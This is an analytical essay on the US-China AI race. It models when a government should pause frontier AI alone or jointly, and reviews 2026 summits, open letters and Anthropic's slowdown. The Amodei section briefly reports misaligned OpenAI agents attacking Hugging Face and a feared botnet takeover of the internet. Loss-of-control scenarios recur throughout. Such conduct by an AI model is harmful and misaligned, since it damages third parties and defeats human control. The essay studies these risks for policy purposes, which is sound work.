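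China specialists disagree about how much weight to give Xi Jinping's mention of losing control of AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls it his first known mention of loss of control specifically in AI, although in January he had warned about future technologies generally. She thinks it is unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as AI safety researchers understand it. "Controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy, and it can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's reference to AI's "inherent" risks hints that they might worry about alignment, since it could mean flaws in the models themselves.

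Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, in the same collection, sees a subtle but meaningful shift in how Chinese leaders approach AI safety. When Chinese models were well behind, officials regulated applications and treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, Chinese leaders talk about safety more. Lu leaves open whether this is opportunism, and notes that China still places only modest requirements on the models themselves.

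It is also doubtful, as Rendall and colleagues argued, that China is racing to superintelligence. Xi never mentioned superintelligence or AGI in his speech. He focused on spreading AI through industry under the "AI Plus" programme, and on training and weather-warning systems for developing countries. He also endorsed open-source AI. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide everything would have little reason to encourage its companies to publish models that rivals could copy.

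None of this is conclusive. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees a commercial motive for open source, because it could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and she expects China to keep competing vigorously. A country that is behind also loses less by publishing. During the conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3 model, which alarmed American policymakers, so Chinese companies may be getting close to the frontier whatever Xi intends.

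If Chinese leaders care less about being first, that would help a treaty almost as much as a high q, because they would have less reason to break a pause. But their restraint could end quickly if they decided that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

### American policy

The American position is much closer to favoring a race. President Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Before meeting Xi in September, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times took as a sign that he would keep opposing guardrails (*‘Under human control’*, 2026).

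Bessent told CNBC in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He was describing the misuse of a rival's AI, not an American AI that nobody controls. This suggests that the administration's q is low, or at least that q has little influence on its thinking. If so, better inspection would not be enough to persuade it to join a pause, unless the threat of a Chinese response made cheating unattractive.

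Washington has nevertheless shown it can hold back its own companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These measures restricted access to finished models, not the training of new ones, but they make an American promise to restrain private laboratories more believable.

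### The autumn summits

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The September summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents. Their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, are almost identical, except that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title does not mean that the two sides are negotiating over superintelligence in Tegmark's sense.

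CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs in September, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. By mid-November the U.S. and Chinese governments were also planning to share best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

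Bessent said the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work. The presidents also differed in public. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

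These agreements do not limit what either country may build. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and his government had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting. A promise about military decisions would not stop a laboratory from training a superintelligence that escaped its control.

The incident channel could be more useful, because a serious accident is evidence about q. If an American model escaped its developers' control and Washington told Beijing, both governments might raise their estimates of q together, as a pause between believers requires. But each would have to admit embarrassing failures to its rival, and the rival would have to believe the reports were honest.

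Neither the United States nor China seems ready to trust the other. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race. Anyone who believed this would see an American offer to pause as a trick by a country that was falling behind. Many Americans would presumably be just as suspicious of a Chinese offer. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

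### Calls for an international agreement

Researchers, AI company employees and at least one other government have asked for more than the two presidents have agreed to. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025, goes furthest by calling for a ban. Soon after its release, the AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories and described the coalition as bipartisan.

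The statement demands a joint pause but does little by itself to create the trust a pause needs. It has no timetable, inspectors or penalties. Many signatures could still help indirectly by convincing each government that the other's voters and scientists take the danger seriously.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, asks for less but comes from people who are building the technology. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatories from leading AI companies on the first day, including Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed the letter.

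The signatories write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI progress. They want the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but they do not ask for a pause. Starting with the tools is sensible, because tools that let each side check what the other is doing would lower the risk of agreeing to a pause later, and a government can help develop them without first deciding that q is high. The companies also have trouble trusting one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

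The British government wants to begin with principles. On 30 November 2026, in a statement from the Prime Minister's Office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham proposed that nations agree to always keep humans in control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

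China and the United States both belong to the G20. China might well sign, since Xi's language about human control is close to Burnham's, but Trump's opposition to global rules makes American support less likely. The independent checks would be the most useful part of the compact for a later pause, provided they covered what laboratories were training as well as what they released. A general promise of human control would add little, since a government that puts q at 5% already expects to keep control and could sign without changing its plans.

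## The case for pausing alone

If talks on a joint pause fail, a government that accepts the suicide-race argument still has to decide whether to stop by itself. Even if it believes that superintelligence will probably escape control, stopping may not make it safer, because a rival could still build one. In the worked example, suppose that q is 30% and the rival will race regardless. A nation that joins the race has a 35% chance of victory, a 35% chance of defeat and a 30% chance of disaster. If it stops, it has no chance of victory, the chance of defeat rises to 70%, and the chance of disaster stays at 30%. Its expected payoff therefore falls from −2.7 to −3.4.

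A nation that stops completely can therefore gain only if its pause changes what the rival does or how dangerous the rival's project is. Roussel and colleagues' threshold for pausing against a racer, 8.9 safe wins, does not apply here, because their pausing state keeps working and sometimes finishes first.

### Tegmark's two positions

Tegmark wrote in 2023 that "no player can pause alone". He was discussing companies, and a government can solve that problem by stopping all of its companies at once. But in 2024 he proposed that each country protect itself, before any treaty, by adopting safety standards that would bar its companies from building AGI they could not control. A government that did this while its rival carried on would be pausing alone.

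That year a reader asked Tegmark what he would advise if there were compelling evidence that China's leaders wanted AGI as quickly as possible. The reader saw only two options: race, or stop and hope that China would change course. Tegmark replied that both countries have a reason to abstain even without an agreement. The American government would disempower itself if it let a company build an uncontrollable AGI, and so would the Chinese Communist Party. He thought leaders had not acted on this interest because they did not yet understand the payoffs.

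This leaves open what to do if China stays unconvinced. Still, Tegmark's two positions are compatible if q is as high as he thinks. At his figure of 90%, a nation gains only 0.10 by racing when its rival does, and a modest benefit from national standards could outweigh that. For a government that puts q at 30%, the gain is seven times as large. Such a government would want a joint pause but would have reason to wait for China before adopting the standards.

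### If the pause makes the race safer

A lone pause pays if it lowers the risk of disaster by more than:

(1−q)L/D

Here q is the risk that remains after the pause, and W equals L. In a joint race between equals, the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from being beaten then cancel out, leaving only the expected loss from disaster. A nation that pauses loses L whenever its rival finishes and keeps control, so pausing makes sense only if the reduction in risk makes up for that loss.

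In the worked example, a lone pause that leaves a 20% risk is worthwhile only if it has removed at least 8.9 percentage points of risk. If a 90% risk remains, removing 1.1 points is enough, because the rival will probably lose control anyway and the pausing nation gives up very little chance of victory. If the risk is below about 11% to begin with, a lone pause cannot be worthwhile on these grounds, even if it removes all of the risk.

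If one nation pauses, its rival could feel less pressure to hurry, and the pausing nation could publish alignment research for the rival to use. In his September essay, Amodei argues that such research has become much more productive. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. Today's models show far more of what can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

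Amodei was describing a pause that companies coordinate. When one nation pauses alone, its research helps only if the rival uses it. Suppose two years of work would halve the risk, from 30% to 15%, for anyone who adopted the results. The pause would then be worthwhile only if the rival were at least 58% likely to adopt them. A rival in a hurry might well ignore any method that slowed it down.

Grace raises similar questions in her 2023 essay for TIME, which compared AI to a crowd on thin ice. Whether to hurry depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one side's precautions protect everyone, and how bad it is to come second. She also considers how other parties respond, which the formula leaves out.

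### If the rival copies the leader

A pause by the leading nation may also slow its rival. Amodei concedes in his November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If the leader stops producing better models, the rival has no new ones to copy or steal and has to find the next improvements itself.

In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose that China is nine months behind and would progress at half speed if it had nobody to copy. The United States could then stop for 18 months before China caught up, twice as long as if China kept its usual speed. A shorter pause would shrink the American lead, but the United States could still win.

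But American companies are also trying to stop the copying. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the post, thinks Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made it harder to train on their models' outputs. Better protection gives the leader more time to pause safely, but it also means that a pause slows the rival less, because the rival already depends less on the leader's models.

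A government would also have trouble judging how much time it had. Bauschard points out that a country can lead in one kind of AI and trail in another. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has better robots and uses AI in more factories. The lead can also change quickly, and an American company that is ahead in September might fall behind in October. A government that overestimated a six-month lead and paused for nine months would discover its mistake too late.

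### If the rival might stop too

The greatest benefit a lone pause could have is that the rival stops too. Suppose q is 30% and the rival will certainly race if the other nation does. Racing yields −2.7. Pausing yields 0 if the rival also pauses and −3.4 if it doesn't, so pausing is better if the rival is more than 21% likely to do the same.

The table gives this figure for several values of q, along with how low a lone pause would have to bring the risk if the rival kept racing.

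| | q = 5% | q = 15% | q = 30% | q = 60% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance needed that the rival stops too | 68% | 39% | 21% | 7% | 1% |
| Or, if it keeps racing, the risk must fall below | Not possible | 4.4% | 21% | 55% | 89% |

A rival that shares the pausing nation's fears has good reason to follow. If Chinese leaders also put q at 30% and see that the United States has really stopped, their expected payoff is −2.0 from racing alone and 0 from stopping too. In a stag hunt where each side can see the other's move, one side can therefore bring about the better equilibrium by moving first. For an American government that puts q at 30%, pausing alone is the better choice if there is more than a 21% chance that China's leaders put q above 10% and believe the American pause is real.

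A rival that doubts the danger would react in the opposite way. If Chinese leaders put q at 5%, an American pause would make the race more attractive to them, because they would expect to gain from it. The pause might still change their minds about the danger, since a government that gives up a lead shows that it takes its own warnings seriously. But they might equally conclude that the Americans had run into technical trouble.

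Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. But they find that certainty implausible, and argue that each nation can influence what the other does through cooperation and perhaps deterrence. This argument supports campaigning for a joint pause at least as much as it supports pausing alone, because a government can negotiate or threaten while its laboratories keep working.

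Stopping may also lower the risk of war. In a March 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it believed American companies were nearing AGI, before their advantage became lasting. Suppose racing brings some chance of war before either side finishes, the war would be as bad as losing control, and stopping removes this danger. At q = 30%, a nation should then stop if the chance of war is above about 11%, even if its rival never does. But the nation that pauses might itself be tempted to attack a rival that kept racing.

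### Jeffrey's disarmament example

Advocates of racing often argue that the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. This dominance argument depends on a premise that is easy to miss. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey pointed it out in *The Logic of Decision*, in a section called "Dominance, and a Fallacy". The blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) goes through his example about nuclear disarmament, from the book's 1983 edition.

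Dominance, where one option is better under every condition, settles a choice only if, in Jeffrey's words, "the probabilities of the conditions are the same, no matter which act is performed". Even if a country would be better off without nuclear weapons in both war and peace, it can't conclude that it should disarm without considering how likely war is. The weapons may deter an attack, so giving them up could make war more likely.

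Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose that an armed country values war at −10 and peace at 0, while a disarmed one values war at −8 and peace at 1. Disarming is then better whether or not war comes. But if the chance of war is 10% when the country is armed and 40% when it is disarmed, keeping the weapons has an expected value of −1 and disarming has one of −2.6.

Jeffrey also saw how an advocate of disarmament could repair the argument. The advocate could grant that nuclear weapons make deliberate war less likely but add that they make accidental war more likely by the same amount. The probability of war would then be the same with or without them, so disarming would be the better choice.

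The fallacy favours disarming in Jeffrey's example but racing in the AI race. At q = 5%, racing dominates pausing in the two-nation model, yet a nation does better to pause if doing so would raise the chance that its rival pauses from zero to more than 68%. However, at this level of q, the nation would gain by racing again once the rival had paused. A rival that foresaw this would not pause, so the nation would first have to make its own pause hard to reverse.

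The nation's choice must also be able to affect the rival's. Jeffrey's original theory counted being a sign of a good outcome in an act's favour, even if the act did nothing to cause that outcome, and many philosophers reject this. Governments deciding about a public pause can avoid that dispute because the rival can see the pause and respond to it. If two governments decided secretly and simultaneously, neither could influence the other, and the ordinary dominance argument would hold for anyone who cares only about what their choice causes.

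### The case for staying in front

The argument so far assumes that both nations are equally likely to lose control of a superintelligence. The best argument against pausing alone is that one nation may be more careful than the other, and by pausing it would let the less careful one go ahead. RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's refusal to stop by itself this way. If its leaders think that AI has about an 80% chance of going well in their hands and only a 60% chance in anyone else's, he writes, "stopping unilaterally becomes a bad bet".

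With those figures in the two-nation model, the careful side expects −2.6 from an even race and −4.2 from stopping. Stopping would be better only if it cut the rival's risk from 40% to below 20%, which would make the rival safer than the careful side. If the careful side were sure to finish first, it would expect −1.0 from racing, and stopping could not improve on that even if it made the rival perfectly safe.

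Amodei adds that a leader can improve what others do, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works to some extent when Anthropic is behind but is more powerful when it is ahead.

A developer with a nine-month lead can also spend several months on safety without losing first place. Bauschard reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects. If they slowed down more, China would pull ahead, run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and, if nothing went wrong, be able to dominate the democracies militarily.

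Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey the Chinese state. The criticism is not quite fair, because Amodei mentions both possibilities. They correspond to the two losses that a country pausing alone faces in the model, disaster with probability q and defeat with probability 1−q. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Bauschard also doubts that a better AI model would be enough for military domination, but he agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

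A nation that pauses may also become worse at alignment research, an argument Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out as part of the case for racing. Results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and stronger systems can do some of the research themselves. After two years, a country that had paused might be studying models that no longer resembled its rival's. This weakens the hope that a lone pause would produce safety methods for everyone.

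These are good reasons for a careful developer to stay near the front, if it really is more careful than its rivals and eventually uses its lead to improve safety. But several rivals can each believe that they are the safer one, and this belief is the source of Tan's saviour premium. Another commenter, Afterimage, suspects Amodei thinks the chance of doom is very low, possibly under 1%, if Anthropic finishes first. A developer with a lead can always conclude that its rival is too close for it to slow down yet.

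The lead may also be too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, since American companies are rarely more than a year ahead. He wants to lengthen the lead with export controls. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a January essay in which he wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI would probably fall within those years.

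### What Amodei proposes and what Anthropic does alone

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing role in building better AI, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet.

His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not anyone else followed. A company gives up far less by letting in evaluators than by stopping, and their access gives rivals a way to check later promises.

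The November essay also proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block the training or release of a dangerous model. Companies would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

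Acting alone, Anthropic is waiting only 14 days, according to Parekh, and safety and security teams can use the new model in the meantime. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 suggests roughly how much longer Anthropic will wait if its competitors have to wait too.

A longer wait imposed only on American companies could still erase much of their lead over China. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, the delays would add up to between 8 and 12 months over four generations of models. The actual delay should be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models. But American legislators who passed this rule would be slowing only their own country, and they would have to decide how much of the lead to give up.

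Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks and the transfer of more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Parekh adds that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better systems for detecting misuse. According to Parekh, Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

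The six-week delay is a real sacrifice against other American companies, which Amodei says are seldom more than a few months apart, but a much smaller one against China. It is best understood as a leader using part of its lead, as the case for staying in front recommends. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is close to the one in the two-nation model, where a nation facing a determined racer gains from racing unless disaster is certain.

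### Replies to Amodei

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but smaller competitors can't. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that big laboratories with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Parekh says the proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That addresses much of Sacks's objection, but not the suspicion that frontier companies would help decide where the frontier begins.

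Others think the plan gives too much to China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. If China's leaders think the danger is small, an American slowdown would help them if the US slowed down alone. The objection is weaker against a slowdown shorter than the American lead, or against the part of Amodei's plan that seeks coordination with China.

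In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doubts Amodei as an advocate for a slowdown. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for one. A leading company would gain from a rule that froze everyone's position. That is a reason for outsiders to design and enforce the rule, though it doesn't show that slowing down is a mistake.

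Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a lone pause is genuine. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would now use its computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. A second reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Even a sincere pause will not persuade rivals to stop if they think it is fake. Embedded evaluators could help by confirming what the company's computers were doing.

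Critics have also attacked Anthropic for withdrawing a stronger promise. From 2023 its safety policy committed the company to pause training if its precautions fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever competitors were doing. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement, signed by Tegmark, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision.

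The two-nation model partly supports Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment, because promising to stop whatever others do is unwise when rivals are no more careful and will race regardless. But competitors can factor a promise into their plans, whereas they learn of a voluntary delay only when the company announces it, and they cannot count on another. Dropping the commitment therefore kept Anthropic free to race but gave up some of its influence over others. Anthropic could have replaced the commitment with one that took effect only when its competitors made the same promise.

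### A promise to stop if others do

A nation can avoid most of the disadvantage of pausing alone by promising to pause if its rival does too. Both stop if the rival accepts; otherwise the race continues and the nation has lost nothing by making the promise. At q = 30%, if the rival would otherwise race, a nation that suspects cheating still does better to keep its promise as long as there is more than a 21% chance that the rival has really stopped.

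Someone still has to decide when the condition is met. If two nations each promise to stop after the other does, both could wait forever, so the promise needs a common date, a definition of what must stop, and an inspector both accept. It also has to specify which others must join. If ten laboratories each had an independent 90% chance of joining, there would be only about a 35% chance that all ten would join. A promise that depended only on rivals close to the frontier would be easier to trigger, but rivals outside the agreement could then catch up.

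OpenAI made a related promise in its 2018 charter. If a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. That promise depends on a rival being ahead rather than stopping, and OpenAI would itself judge whether the rival qualified.

RogerDearnaley reads Anthropic as asking for every frontier laboratory, including itself, to slow down, while refusing to stop alone unless doom looks inevitable. This comes close to a conditional promise, but Amodei wants laboratories to be coordinated by law because he thinks only a law can ensure that everyone complies. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans, with laboratories proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. VandeHei and Allen note that the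 leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but that by December there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asks all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" without waiting for legislation. The laboratories would negotiate it together, and third parties could verify it. The letter presents this as a supplement to government action, because AI may advance too quickly for laws alone. Under such an agreement, each laboratory could slow down without losing its place to the others, although a framework among American companies would still leave out China.

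Governments have made conditional promises about other dangerous technologies. In June 1963, after years of negotiations over nuclear testing, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. Kennedy's promise carried little risk because other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the air, and the United States could resume testing if the Soviet Union did. A government that made the same promise about superintelligence might not discover a breach until its rival was too far ahead to catch.
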